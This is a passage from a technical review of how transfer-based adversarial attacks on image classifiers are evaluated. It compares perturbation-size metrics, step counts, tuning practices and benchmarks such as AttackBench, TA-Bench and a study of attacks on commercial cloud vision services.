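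Stopping an attack at a given size also differs from rerunning it with a smaller step, because an attack stopped early uses fewer gradients. With signed steps of 1.6, a momentum attack could reach an RMSE of 6.4 after four steps, while I-FGSM may need all ten to come close. If the researcher stops both at that size, momentum has used four gradients and I-FGSM ten. Rerunning momentum with a smaller step lets it use ten as well. Wang, Ren and colleagues' requirement that attacks have almost converged at τ addresses the same problem.

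The target must also be a size that every attack can reach. Even when Chen and colleagues let plain signed steps continue until the RMSE began to fall, the final RMSE was only 7.8 to 9.2, depending on the surrogate. A target of 12 would exclude that attack unless they changed its step size. The target can also be too small for an attack with a random start. The random start alone has an RMSE of about 9.2, so a comparison at RMSE 7 needs a smaller random start or none.

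### Plotting success against size

A single target size can favour one attack by accident. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, therefore plot the success rate over the whole range of sizes. Their measure of size, which they call distortion, is the RMSE. The curve is

$$P(D) = \Pr\big(\text{dist}(x_a, x) < D\big)$$

where x_a is an adversarial example that fools the victim. To find it, they take the direction u of a finished perturbation, scaled to an RMSE of 1, and look for the shortest distance along it that works:

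$$d = \min\{\,s : \text{the victim misclassifies } x + s\,u\,\}$$

They then place the transfer attack between two reference attacks on the same victim. One is a white-box attack, which uses the victim's own gradients. The other has no surrogate and sees only the labels the victim returns, for up to 2,000 queries. If d̄ is the average distance each attack needs, the score is

$$T = \frac{\bar d_{\text{query}} - \bar d_{\text{transfer}}}{\bar d_{\text{query}} - \bar d_{\text{white}}}$$

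T is 1 when the transfer attack needs no more distortion than the white-box attack, and 0 when it needs as much as the query attack. If the average distortion is 0.2 for the white-box attack, 10 for the query attack and 6 for the transfer attack, T is 0.41.

Maho and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet networks as surrogates and victims, on 100 images that all 48 classify correctly. DI scored −0.16 on average with a randomly chosen surrogate and 0.52 with the best one. The negative score means that DI with a random surrogate typically needed more distortion than an attack with no surrogate. A success rate at one large perturbation bound would not show this, because it ignores how much distortion each success needed.

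The curves also cross, so the ranking of the attacks depends on the perturbation size at which they are compared. DI was better on average than DeepFool and BP, two attacks that look for small perturbations on the surrogate. But DeepFool and BP beat DI on images that needed little distortion, while DI did much better on images that needed more.

A few very difficult images can dominate the score T, but not the curve, because T averages distances without an upper limit. With the worst choice of surrogate, two of the paper's example images needed distortions of 88 and 129 on the 0 to 255 scale, which are large enough to ruin a picture. Measuring the area under the curve only up to the largest acceptable distortion would avoid this problem.

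The method also gives the attacker information that an ordinary transfer attack lacks, because finding d requires querying the victim at many points along the direction. Maho and colleagues acknowledge that their definition shows transfer at its best. Under this definition, P(D) can never fall as D grows, because an image counts as a success if any smaller perturbation in the same direction worked. Chen and colleagues' rescaling test counts only the enlarged perturbation, which is why its success rate could drop.

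Maho and colleagues' search is a form of rescaling, but they have some evidence that it is reasonable for their three transfer attacks, which are DI, TAIG (based on integrated gradients) and DWP (which uses pruned copies of the surrogate). They ran each attack with different values of ε and compared success at the same final norm. The results were similar across values of ε, so the directions found under tight and loose bounds worked about equally well. Other attacks would need to be checked separately.

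A researcher can also plot each attack's success rate against perturbation size without this extra search, by rerunning the attack at, say, RMSE 3, 6, 9 and 12 and testing every finished perturbation once on the victim. This curve measures what an attacker would achieve without querying the victim, and it can fall as the size increases. If one attack leads at every size, the choice of size doesn't affect the ranking, but if two curves cross, the result should include the size at which they cross.

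### Minimum-norm attacks and AttackBench

Research on white-box attacks has used such curves for longer. Its attacks fall into two families, which pursue the same two goals in different ways. Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD raise the loss as far as possible within a given size. Minimum-norm attacks such as DeepFool look for the smallest perturbation that makes the model give a wrong answer:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to the model misclassifying } x+\delta$$

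Papers usually report a success rate at one ε for the first family and a median perturbation size for the second. Both numbers can be read from a curve of success rate against perturbation size. The success rate is the curve's height at ε, and the median is the size at which the curve reaches 50%.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, turn the whole curve into a score. They plot the model's remaining accuracy against perturbation size and measure the area A under this curve up to a size ε₀, so a smaller area means a stronger attack. For a reference, they combine all the attacks they tested and keep the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The combined attack has area A*, and ε₀ is the size at which it reduces accuracy to zero. If ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, the score is

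$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

They call ξ local optimality. It is 1 for an attack that always matches the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the collection, and 0 for one that never succeeds below ε₀. For example, if ρ is 0.8 and ε₀ is 10, an attack that never succeeds has an area of 8. If the combined attack has an area of 3, an attack with an area of 4 scores (8 − 4)/(8 − 3), or 0.8. The final ranking uses each attack's average score over several models. The combined attack depends on which attacks are in the collection, so an attack's score can drop when someone adds a better one.

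AttackBench also limits how many forward passes (computing the model's output) and backward passes (computing a gradient) an attack can make. Limiting steps wouldn't be enough, because some attacks restart several times or search for their own settings at each run. When an attack reaches this limit, the benchmark stops it and keeps the best adversarial example it found, even if the attack's own code would have returned the last one.

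These are white-box tests, so the rankings don't show which attack transfers best. They may even favour attacks that transfer badly, as minimum-norm attacks tend to. Maho and colleagues' results fit this. Even after they extended DeepFool's perturbations as far as each victim required, DeepFool scored 0.03 with the best surrogate, compared with 0.52 for DI.

The curves and pass counts carry over easily to transfer tests. The rule of keeping the best example needs to change, because the attacker may use only the surrogate to choose that example. Using the victim to choose it would give the attacker access to the victim.

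The benchmark also showed that implementations of the same attack can differ enough to make a comparison unfair, even when perturbation size and computation are controlled. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise tests of 102 attack implementations on nine networks. On small images, the attack APGD reached an optimality of 90.9% with one library's code and 26% with another's. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A new attack can therefore appear to beat an old one because the old one was poorly implemented. Reproducing a baseline's published success rate before changing its perturbation size would catch many of these errors.

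### Scoring each success by its size

The last procedure lets perturbations differ in size but gives less credit for larger ones. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, define the score over n images as

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{victim misclassifies } x'_i]\; R(D_i)$$

Here D_i is the size of the change to image i, and R is a reward that falls as D_i grows. The score equals the success rate multiplied by the average reward among the successes. In their L∞ experiments, Liu and colleagues measure size by the bound ε and set the reward to 1/ε. They report each attack at the setting that gives it the highest score:

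| Attack | Success (%) | Average reward | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 61.1 | 0.0759 | 4.64 |
| DI+TI | 57.3 | 0.1101 | 6.31 |
| DI+TI+MI | 63.9 | 0.1147 | 7.33 |
| DI+TI+MI with a bound for each image | 69.4 | 0.1358 | 9.42 |

The score given here for DI+TI is the product of the other two columns, but the paper prints 5.68, which doesn't equal that product. DI+TI has a lower success rate than DI but a higher score with either figure, because its successes come at a bound of about 9 instead of 13.

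With a reward of 1/ε and the same ε for every image, an attack's score is its success rate divided by ε. The best ε is where a line from the origin to the curve of success rate against ε is steepest. The reward formula determines how much size matters, and we can't determine by measurement which formula is right. For example, an attack that succeeds on 40% of images at ε = 4 and one that succeeds on all of them at ε = 10 get the same score with a reward of 1/ε. The second scores higher with 1/√ε, and the first scores higher with 1/ε². The reward 1/ε also grows without limit as the change shrinks, so images the victim already misclassifies have to be excluded. Otherwise an attacker could earn an enormous reward by changing them almost imperceptibly.

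The attack in the last row of the table raises ε in five stages, from 4 to 20, and stops when a separate group of networks no longer recognises the image with much confidence. More difficult images therefore get larger perturbations. At the same average reward, its success rate was up to 16 points higher than that of DI+TI+MI with a single bound. The comparison is unequal in other respects, because the new attack used three additional networks to decide when to stop, and Liu and colleagues chose the confidence threshold that gave the best score on the victim.

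A score of this kind can use any measure of size, including human judgement. In a 2021 competition that Liu and colleagues won, referees rated the quality of each changed image from 1 to 5, and each successful attack earned points in proportion to its rating.

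## Choosing the number of steps and tuning each attack

Giving every attack the usual ten steps favors those that transfer best within that limit over those that are still improving when they reach it.

Suppose attack A fools the victim model on 50% of images after ten steps and 45% after fifty, while attack B fools it on 46% and 60%. A leads by 4 percentage points after ten steps, but B leads by 15 after fifty. If each attack uses the better of its two step counts, B leads by 10.

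### Success by step

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recommends plotting the success rate on the victim against the number of steps. In its curves, MI, NI and another momentum attack, PI, stop improving within ten steps, and further steps can lower their success rate. PI resembles NI but looks ahead along only the latest gradient, not the accumulated ones. NI beats MI only in the early steps, so the ranking also depends on the number of steps.

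Attacks without momentum need more steps, so Zhao and colleagues gave 50 steps to attacks that transform the image, disrupt the network's internal features or modify the surrogate. Targeted attacks can need even more. In *Logit Margin Matters*, their success was still rising between steps 100 and 300.

A success-by-step curve is hard to interpret without the perturbation sizes. With a step size of 1.6, no pixel value can have moved by more than 4.8 after three steps, so part of the early rise in success may come from growing perturbations. The interpretation also depends on how the step size is set. A single run with a fixed step size can produce the whole curve, but if the step size is ε divided by the total number of steps, each point requires a separate run, and runs with more steps take smaller steps.

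### Giving each attack its best step

Wang, Ren and colleagues ran attacks for 100 steps of 2/255 and found that MI transferred best at an intermediate step. Scoring MI at step 100 would have understated it and flattered their own attack. They instead chose the step for each image with a leave-one-out rule:

$$t_i^* = \arg\max_{t}\; \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb{1}[C(x_j^t)\ne y_j], \qquad \text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[C(x_i^{t_i^*})\ne y_i]$$

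Here C is the victim's answer, x_j^t is image j after t steps, y_j is its correct label and N is the number of images. For each image, the rule finds the step at which the victim misclassifies the most *other* images and tests the image at that step. An image's own result therefore can't influence the choice of its step. Counting an image as a success if any of the 100 steps worked would be much more generous, since every image would get 100 chances.

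With many images, the rule usually selects the same step for all of them. Leaving out one image lowers the success count at each step by at most one, so a step with at least two more successes than any other is selected for every image. The success rate is then the highest point of the success-by-step curve.

Ties can produce odd results. Suppose an attack succeeds on images 1 and 2 at step 1, and on images 3 and 4 at step 2. For image 1, the other three images give one success at step 1 and two at step 2, so the rule picks step 2, where the attack fails on image 1. The same happens for the other three images, so the score is 0%, although either step alone would give 50%. In a large test the effect is usually small, because a tie affects only images on which the tied steps disagree.

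Applying the rule requires the victim's output for every image at every step, or 100,000 outputs for 1,000 images and 100 steps. The chosen step can also differ between victims. The result is therefore an estimate of the attack's best case. A blind attacker has to fix the step in advance and would usually do worse.

The rule is still useful for checking whether an attack's lead depends on the stopping point. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and each attack at its best step, the average success rate against seven victims was 43.7% for PGD and 55.5% for MI. MI's lead therefore doesn't depend on stopping at step ten, although the rule doesn't control perturbation size.

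### The Large RMSE Attack

It is easy to mistake a change in the stopping rule for a better attack. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Going Far Boosts Attack Transferability, but Do Not Do It*, the early version of their paper on the L2 norm. Their Large RMSE Attack (LARA) changes only when an attack stops, continuing until the RMSE falls instead of for ten steps. It does not query the victim model, so an attacker without access to that model could use it.

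The table compares ten steps with LARA for plain PGD and for PGD with DI and TI. Success rates are averages over the same nine victims as before.

| Surrogate | PGD: RMSE | PGD: success (%) | DI+TI: RMSE | DI+TI: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 7.31 → 8.06 | 60.3 → 61.9 | 8.46 → 11.52 | 43.1 → 51.8 |
| ResNet50 | 6.39 → 7.82 | 34.6 → 37.3 | 7.80 → 10.88 | 38.6 → 45.7 |
| InceptionV3 | 6.17 → 9.20 | 24.3 → 26.8 | 6.79 → 10.04 | 31.9 → 38.9 |
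| DenseNet121 | 6.40 → 8.91 | 36.2 → 41.8 | 7.50 → 10.64 | 39.9 → 48.0 |

With DI and TI on VGG16, LARA raised success against one victim, DenseNet201, from 58.0% to 69.9%. Chen and colleagues describe the overall improvement as about 20%, but this is a relative figure, which for DI and TI amounts to 7 to 9 percentage points. LARA hardly helped against one adversarially trained victim, a ResNeXt101. When the attack on VGG16 also used momentum, LARA lowered success against that victim from 20.2% to 17.8%.

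Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to perturbation size, but Zhao and colleagues' curves suggest that DI and TI hadn't converged after ten steps. On InceptionV3, LARA increased the RMSE by almost half both with and without DI and TI, but the success rate rose by 7.0 points with them and only 2.5 points without. Added size alone would not explain such different gains, so these results support the convergence explanation.

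Chen and colleagues intended LARA as a warning about comparisons that fix only ε. LARA would rank above the attack it came from in such a comparison, although they think it reveals no new weakness in the networks.

### Equal settings for similar attacks

Like the number of steps, the number of transformed copies of the image used at each step can favour an attack. DI originally used one copy. Later attacks, including VT and Admix, average the gradients of several copies. VT adds random noise to the image, and Admix mixes in a little of an image from another class.

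Zhao and colleagues show that the number of copies can change which attack looks better. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 as the victim and 20 copies for each attack, DI succeeded on 76.5% of images and VT on 68.6%. With only one copy, DI succeeded on 65.4%, which made it look worse than VT with 20.

They then ran five attacks of this kind with 50 steps and five copies each, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ε = 16/255. The last column of the table is converted from their average PSNR.

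| Attack | DenseNet121 (%) | VGG19 (%) | Inception-v3 (%) | ViT (%) | Approximate RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 99.0 | 99.1 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 10.2 |
| TI | 96.9 | 96.1 | 63.0 | 34.5 | 10.3 |
| SI | 93.8 | 85.6 | 61.8 | 29.5 | 10.5 |
| VT | 95.4 | 92.5 | 67.1 | 35.9 | 11.0 |
| Admix | 86.7 | 83.5 | 53.4 | 26.5 | 10.4 |

DI, the oldest of the five attacks, has the highest success rate on every victim. Zhao and colleagues didn't match perturbation sizes across the attacks, but DI's perturbations are the smallest, so larger perturbations can't explain its higher success rate.

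They attribute DI's lead to its more varied inputs, measuring variety by how much each transformation changed the logit of the network's top answer. DI scored 0.23, more than a hundred times TI's 0.0017. SI scored 0.00039, VT 0.000091 and Admix −0.035. The explanation fits DI's lead but not the rest of the ranking, because VT beats SI on all four victims despite its lower score. The measure also depends on the sign of the change, and by magnitude alone Admix would have the second most varied inputs.

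Equal settings can also change the attacks themselves. Zhao and colleagues reduced each attack to its core technique, so they ran Admix without SI, which it normally includes. They did this because some papers compare a new attack combined with an old one against the old one alone, a practice that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues criticise in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022). The original Admix paper, for example, compared Admix plus SI with SI alone. This comparison can show that adding Admix improves SI, but not that Admix is better than SI.

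### Stronger baselines in TA-Bench

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* for testing attacks in combination, since an attacker can combine them. Their benchmark, TA-Bench, covers more than 30 attacks. It uses ten networks as both surrogates and victims, and another 15 only as victims. The main tests use 100 steps of size 1/255 and ε = 8/255.

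TA-Bench reports the victims' accuracy. All victims classify the original images correctly, so the success rate is 100% minus that accuracy. Averaged over the ten surrogates, I-FGSM succeeded on 8.4% of images. The best combination of standard techniques reached 57.6% by using random noise, DI, TI and PI and dropping random patches of the perturbation during the attack. Replacing PI with NI or MI changed the result by less than 0.1 percentage points. Adding SI lowered it to 56.9%, and adding Admix lowered it to 55.9%, so a technique that helps on its own can reduce the success rate when combined with others.

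NAA and FIA raised the success rate when added to I-FGSM but lowered it when added to the strong combination. NAA, which disrupts the internal features that matter most to the network's answer, succeeded on 27.4% of images when added to I-FGSM, more than three times the rate of I-FGSM alone. Added to the strong combination, it succeeded on 57.4%, slightly below the combination alone. FIA, a similar attack, also beat I-FGSM by a wide margin but lowered the strong combination's success rate to 45.9%.

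Li and colleagues also built a simple baseline for each of three attacks that average many gradients per step: VT, TAIG and the interaction-penalising attack of Wang, Ren and colleagues. VT, for instance, computes 20 gradients per step. Each baseline used the same transformations and the same number of gradients as the corresponding attack, and transferred better. The averaging may therefore have contributed more than the mechanisms proposed for these attacks. This weakens the case for the interaction penalty in particular, because its 25-point lead was over PGD, which computes only one gradient per step.

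Li and colleagues tuned the attacks with adjustable settings on 500 images that they didn't use in the test. For each surrogate, they tuned the attacks against the other nine main networks, then also tested them on 15 additional victims not used in the tuning. This setup is closer to a blind attacker's situation than the leave-one-out rule is, because the attacker can tune on networks they own.

Using separate images for tuning and final testing matters because the best of many settings looks better than it is. A success rate of 50% measured on 500 images has a standard error of 2.2 points. If a researcher tried 100 equally good settings and the errors were independent, the highest measured rate would be about 5.6 points above the true rate. Errors are correlated when all settings are tested on the same images, so the exaggeration would be smaller. It would still favor attacks with more settings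 to try, unless the final test used new images.

TA-Bench doesn't match perturbation sizes, and its main results don't include the L2 norms that the attacks reached. It does include a separate test with an L2 limit of 5 on the 0 to 1 scale, which corresponds to an RMSE of about 3.3 for a 224 by 224 colour image.

### A common backbone in the 2026 benchmark

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues gave all iterative untargeted attacks ten steps. They used the momentum-based attack MI as the base for most attacks that transform the image, change the loss, alter the surrogate or use several surrogates. This removes the advantage a new attack with momentum would have over an old one without it.

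Several newer attacks then did worse than older ones. VT with momentum, published in 2021, succeeded on 48.8% of images on average over the twelve victim models. Two later attacks that adapt the step size, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reached 31.0% and 34.9%. Wang and colleagues take such results as a sign that comparisons in earlier papers were unfair.

The benchmark agrees with Zhao and colleagues on DI better than the two studies' rankings suggest. Admix beats DI in the benchmark by 53.0% to 45.6% over the twelve victims, but the benchmark equalises steps, not gradient computations, and Admix by default uses several copies per step. DEM, which averages gradients over several resized copies much as a DI attack with more copies would, beats Admix with 65.5%. More recent attacks do much better than any of these, with OPS reaching 90.4%.

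The ten-step limit may also have affected Wang and colleagues' general conclusion from the benchmark that attacks that converge faster tend to transfer better. With only ten steps, a slow attack is at a disadvantage even if it would eventually transfer just as well. Running the same attacks for 50 or 100 steps would show whether the relationship still holds.

None of the three benchmarks matches perturbation sizes:

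| Benchmark | Steps for iterative untargeted attacks | Other settings held equal | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 10 with momentum, 50 for other classes | Number of copies or network layer, within each class | PSNR reported, not matched |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | Gradient computations for three attacks; a strong common baseline | Shared L∞ or L2 limit; no measured norms in the main results |
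| Wang and colleagues | 10 | MI as the backbone for most classes | Shared L∞ limit; no L2 norms beside the success rates |

### The choice of surrogate

The best surrogate can also depend on the attack, so testing only I-FGSM can lead to a different choice of surrogate than testing a stronger attack. In TA-Bench, ResNet-50 was the best of the ten surrogates for I-FGSM, with a success rate of 12.2%, compared with 9.7% for the vision transformer ViT-B. With the strong combination of techniques, ViT-B was the best at 67.3%, and ResNet-50 reached 64.3%.

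The surrogate's training affects the success rate, as does its architecture. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B have the same architecture but were trained differently. When Li and colleagues added SE, an attack designed for vision transformers, to the strong combination, the success rate was 64.1% with ViT-B as the surrogate, 81.4% with DeiT-B and 75.3% with BEiT-B.

A network's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how well it works as a surrogate either. Zhao and colleagues tested IAA, which modifies a ResNet-50 to improve transfer. The modified network classified only 34.9% of the original images correctly, but adversarial examples computed on it fooled DenseNet121 99.5% of the time.

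A benchmark that uses only undefended surrogates can seriously understate how well attacks transfer to defended victims, making the defences look stronger than they are. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one adversarially trained victim misclassified 22.2% of the images before any attack. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PGD had a success rate of 22.1% and DI 22.9%, so neither had any real effect. RFA, which computes its perturbations on an adversarially trained surrogate, reached 62.0%. Against DiffPure, a defence that tries to remove perturbations with an image-generating model, the rates were 13.1% for PGD, 16.1% for DI and 69.4% for RFA.

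Perturbation size may explain part of RFA's advantage. RFA's perturbations had an RMSE of about 15.1, compared with 10.0 for PGD. The bound of ε = 16 was also twice the bound used to train the defended victim and RFA's surrogate. When Zhao and colleagues lowered ε to 8, RFA fooled DenseNet121 on only 22.7% of images, while PGD fooled it on 53.9%.

Even at ε = 16, a robust surrogate isn't better against every victim. RFA did slightly worse than PGD on DenseNet121 and VGG19, but on an undefended vision transformer it succeeded on 73.3% of images, compared with 21.2% for PGD. A comparison that includes defended victims should therefore use at least one defended surrogate alongside the ordinary ones and report each surrogate's results separately.

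## Checking the link between size and transfer in large studies

If larger perturbations transfer better, any study that records perturbation size across many attacks should show it. Of two large studies that checked, one found a strong positive correlation between attack success and the L2 norm of the perturbation, and the other found almost none.

### Four cloud services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Yuhao Mao and colleagues attacked the image-recognition services that Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu sell online. They combined nine attacks with surrogates of different architecture, depth and training to get 180 settings, and ran each on the same 200 ImageNet photographs, which gave 36,000 adversarial examples. The images measured 512 by 512 pixels. The perturbation bound was 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, or 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, well above the usual 16.

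These services return several labels with confidence scores. The researchers listed the correct labels for each class by hand and ignored any returned label below a confidence threshold. They counted an attack as successful if no correct label remained. They calculated the success rate over every example sent, so it includes photographs that a service would have got wrong without an attack.

On each service, the misclassification rate had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the L2 norm, but at most 0.41 with the L∞ norm. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 means none.) The two norms also had a correlation of 0.51 with each other, so Mao and colleagues subtracted the part of L∞ that L2 predicts. With each variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the calculation is

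$$e = X_\infty - 0.51\,X_2, \qquad \text{Cov}(e, Y) = r_{\infty Y} - 0.51\, r_{2Y}$$

where Y is the misclassification rate. The results lie between −0.044 and −0.069. The paper calls them correlations, but they are covariances, because e has a standard deviation of only 0.86. Dividing by 0.86 gives correlations of −0.05 to −0.08, which are still close to zero.

The weak link with L∞ comes partly from the study's design. Five of the nine attacks shared the bound of 0.1, and the iterative ones all reached it, so L∞ hardly varied among them and couldn't explain differences in their success. The result therefore doesn't show that a larger ε is useless, especially since a larger ε also allows a larger L2 norm.

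The link with L2 depends mostly on differences between three groups of attacks. The paper's regression compares each attack with UAP, which builds one perturbation for all images. FGSM and a similar single-step attack succeeded 7 to 8 percentage points more often than UAP. PGD and two other bounded attacks succeeded about as often as UAP. Three minimum-norm attacks, including DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner, were about 5 points below UAP. The L2 norms of the perturbations follow roughly the same order. But the groups' perturbations also differ in direction and in how much they raise the surrogate loss, so the correlation can't separate the effect of size from the effects of direction and loss.

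Mao and colleagues therefore tried perturbations that use no gradient. They changed every pixel value by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, which gives the largest L2 norm the bound allows. They redrew the noise until the surrogate gave a wrong answer, up to 1,000 times. The table compares this noise with the average over all settings with ResNet surrogates. The values in the FGSM column are estimates, equal to each service's mean plus the attack's average advantage of 7.2 points.

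| Service | All attacks, average (%) | FGSM, estimated (%) | Random noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 30.4 | 39.1 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 26.5 | 36.7 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 13.6 | 25.4 |
| Amazon | 7.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 |

Random noise does better than the FGSM estimate on every service, although FGSM's perturbations are almost as large and follow the surrogate's gradient. One possible reason is that the services fail on very noisy photographs. Another is that the rates cover only images that are hard to recognise, on which random noise fools the surrogate most easily, and so overstate what noise can do. Mao and colleagues also found that images the surrogate misclassified before any attack transferred at least as well as the others in every comparison.

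The noise test shows that a large perturbation can cause errors even when its direction isn't useful. It doesn't show how much an attack would gain from being larger, because it never enlarges the same perturbation. A cleaner test would apply the noise to a random quarter of the pixel values and then to all of them, which doubles the L2 norm and leaves L∞ at 0.1. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* concludes in its slides that dense perturbations, which change many pixels, transfer better than sparse ones.

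The study also measured the surrogate's confidence in its wrong answer. Transfer success rose with the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities (p = 0.002) but had no clear relation to the gap between the two highest logits (p = 0.303). With one surrogate, raising Carlini and Wagner's κ from 60 to 200 did not improve transfer to Amazon's service. The probability gap can't exceed 1, and with two classes a logit gap of 7 already makes it 0.998. Transfer may therefore improve until the surrogate is nearly certain and then level off. A logit margin can still serve as a common stopping rule, but a higher margin doesn't reliably improve transfer.

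### Eighteen victims of four kinds

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested 12 attacks on seven surrogates (four convolutional networks and three vision transformers). Half of the attacks suit only some surrogates. The 18 victims include four convolutional networks, seven transformers, four spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses, and three dynamic networks, which examine one part of the image after another. They used 5,000 images that every surrogate classified correctly and set ε = 16/255. PGD took 40 steps of 2/255. Their success rate counts only adversarial examples that fooled the surrogate.

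They report little correlation between transfer and L2 norm. The norms were larger with Inception-v3 than with the other surrogates, and the paper's wording suggests that different attacks on the same surrogate had fairly similar norms.

Transfer usually improved as ε rose, but the ranking of the attacks changed. An exception to the improvement was the interaction-penalising attack of Wang, Ren and colleagues, which transferred better to convolutional networks at ε = 16 than at ε = 32.

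### Reconciling the two results

A narrow range of sizes would weaken the correlation even if size mattered just as much. Suppose r is the correlation over a wide range, and u is the standard deviation of the sizes in a narrower range divided by that in the wide one. If the slope and the scatter stay the same, the correlation in the narrower range is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

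With r = 0.8 and u = 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.32. The study designs make this explanation likely, because Mao and colleagues included three attacks that minimise their perturbations, while most of the attacks that Yu and colleagues chose are designed to maximise the loss within a single bound.

Mixing victims has a similar effect. In Yu and colleagues' tests, PGD examples from ResNet-50 fooled a spiking ResNet-34 on 53.8% of images and a Swin transformer on only 2.9%. The perturbations were the same, so their L2 norm can't explain any of the gap.

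Mao and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating a separate correlation for each service. In their results with ResNet surrogates, the choice of service accounts for 64.5% of the variation in success. They sent every example to all four services, so size can account for at most the other 35.5%. Combining the services would therefore limit the correlation to √0.355, or about 0.60, however strong the link was on each service. It isn't clear whether Yu and colleagues combined their victims, so this explanation is plausible but unproven for their result.

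Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels and the other surrogates take 224 by 224, so the same RMSE gives an L2 norm 33% larger on Inception-v3. Inception-v3 was also the weakest of the four convolutional surrogates. The next table shows how much the difference in image size could matter. The victim counts are averages from Yu and colleagues, and the norms assume that RMSE is the same on every surrogate as in Zhao and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, 10.0 for PGD and 14.6 for MI.

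| Surrogate | PGD: L2 norm | PGD: victims fooled, of 18 | MI: L2 norm | MI: victims fooled, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 15.2 | 5.49 | 22.2 | 6.91 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.2 | 4.22 | 22.2 | 6.51 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.2 | 5.19 | 22.2 | 7.50 |
| Inception-v3 | 20.3 | 2.42 | 29.7 | 4.04 |

MI has the larger perturbation and fools more victims on every surrogate. Over the eight results, the number of victims fooled correlates at 0.60 with RMSE but only 0.05 with the L2 norm. The difference in image size could therefore hide a strong relation between perturbation size and transfer almost completely. How much it hid in the actual data depends on the measured norms.

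The choice of attacks also matters. None of Mao and colleagues' nine attacks transforms the image or alters the surrogate to improve transfer, so perturbation size was one of the main differences between them. Several of the attacks in Yu and colleagues' study do. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DI fooled DenseNet121 on 85.4% of images and MI fooled it on 67.1%, even though Zhao and colleagues measured DI's perturbations as about 30% smaller.

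The order of DI and MI can reverse on another kind of victim. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, DI beat MI on ResNet-50 by 36.7% to 21.6%, but MI beat DI on the spiking ResNet-34 by 80.2% to 68.7%. The spiking network is easy to fool, since even plain PGD succeeded on 57.3% of images. Perturbation size may matter more against such victims, which would also fit the effect of random noise on the cloud services. This is a guess, because neither study varied size alone.

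Averaging can strengthen a correlation without any change in the underlying effect. Suppose half the images receive small perturbations, which succeed 10% of the time, and half receive large ones, which succeed 20% of the time. The correlation between size and success is 0.14 across single images but 1 across the two group averages. Mao and colleagues correlated size with a misclassification rate, so each data point must cover a group of images. They don't state whether a point is one of the 180 settings or an average over a whole attack. A correlation of 0.8 therefore gives little idea of how well size predicts success on a single image.

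The benchmark by Zhao and colleagues makes it possible to compare the link between size and success across victims, using the same perturbations. Their tables give PSNR and success rates for 25 attack variants, all with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With PSNR's sign reversed so that higher values mean larger perturbations, its correlation with success is 0.56 on a vision transformer, 0.46 on Inception-v3 and −0.05 on DenseNet121. Sixteen of the 25 variants succeed on more than 90% of images against DenseNet121, which leaves little room for size to make a difference.

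The correlation of 0.56 on the transformer comes largely from seven attack variants, five that train a network to generate perturbations and two that use adversarially trained surrogates. Without them, it falls to about 0.23. The same set of perturbations can give a moderate correlation or none, depending on the victim and on which attacks the researcher includes.

### Whether L2 is the right measure of size

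The L2 norm ignores where in the image a change occurs. People notice noise more easily in a clear sky than in foliage, and SSIM takes this into account. For two matching patches a and b, the usual formula is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² is its variance, σ_ab is the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. The score for a whole image is the average over its patches. Suppose an attack adds noise that is uncorrelated with the image and has an RMSE of 10. SSIM falls to about 0.52 on a smooth patch with a standard deviation of 5, but only to about 0.97 on a textured patch with a standard deviation of 40.

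LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the features it computes for each. A lower value means the images are more similar. A perturbation that disrupts many networks may also disrupt the one LPIPS uses, and so raise the score more than the visible change warrants. LPIPS may therefore partly measure how well an attack transfers.

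Zhao and colleagues used PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, ΔE (a colour difference) and FID, which compares the features of a whole set of adversarial images with those of the originals. All the attacks had the same bound of 16/255. The table shows seven of the attacks, with RMSE converted from PSNR.

| Attack | RMSE | SSIM | LPIPS | Success on DenseNet121 (%) | Success on ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 79.6 | 21.2 |
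| DI | 10.2 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 99.0 | 36.9 |
| FIA | 12.0 | 0.647 | 0.225 | 97.5 | 61.8 |
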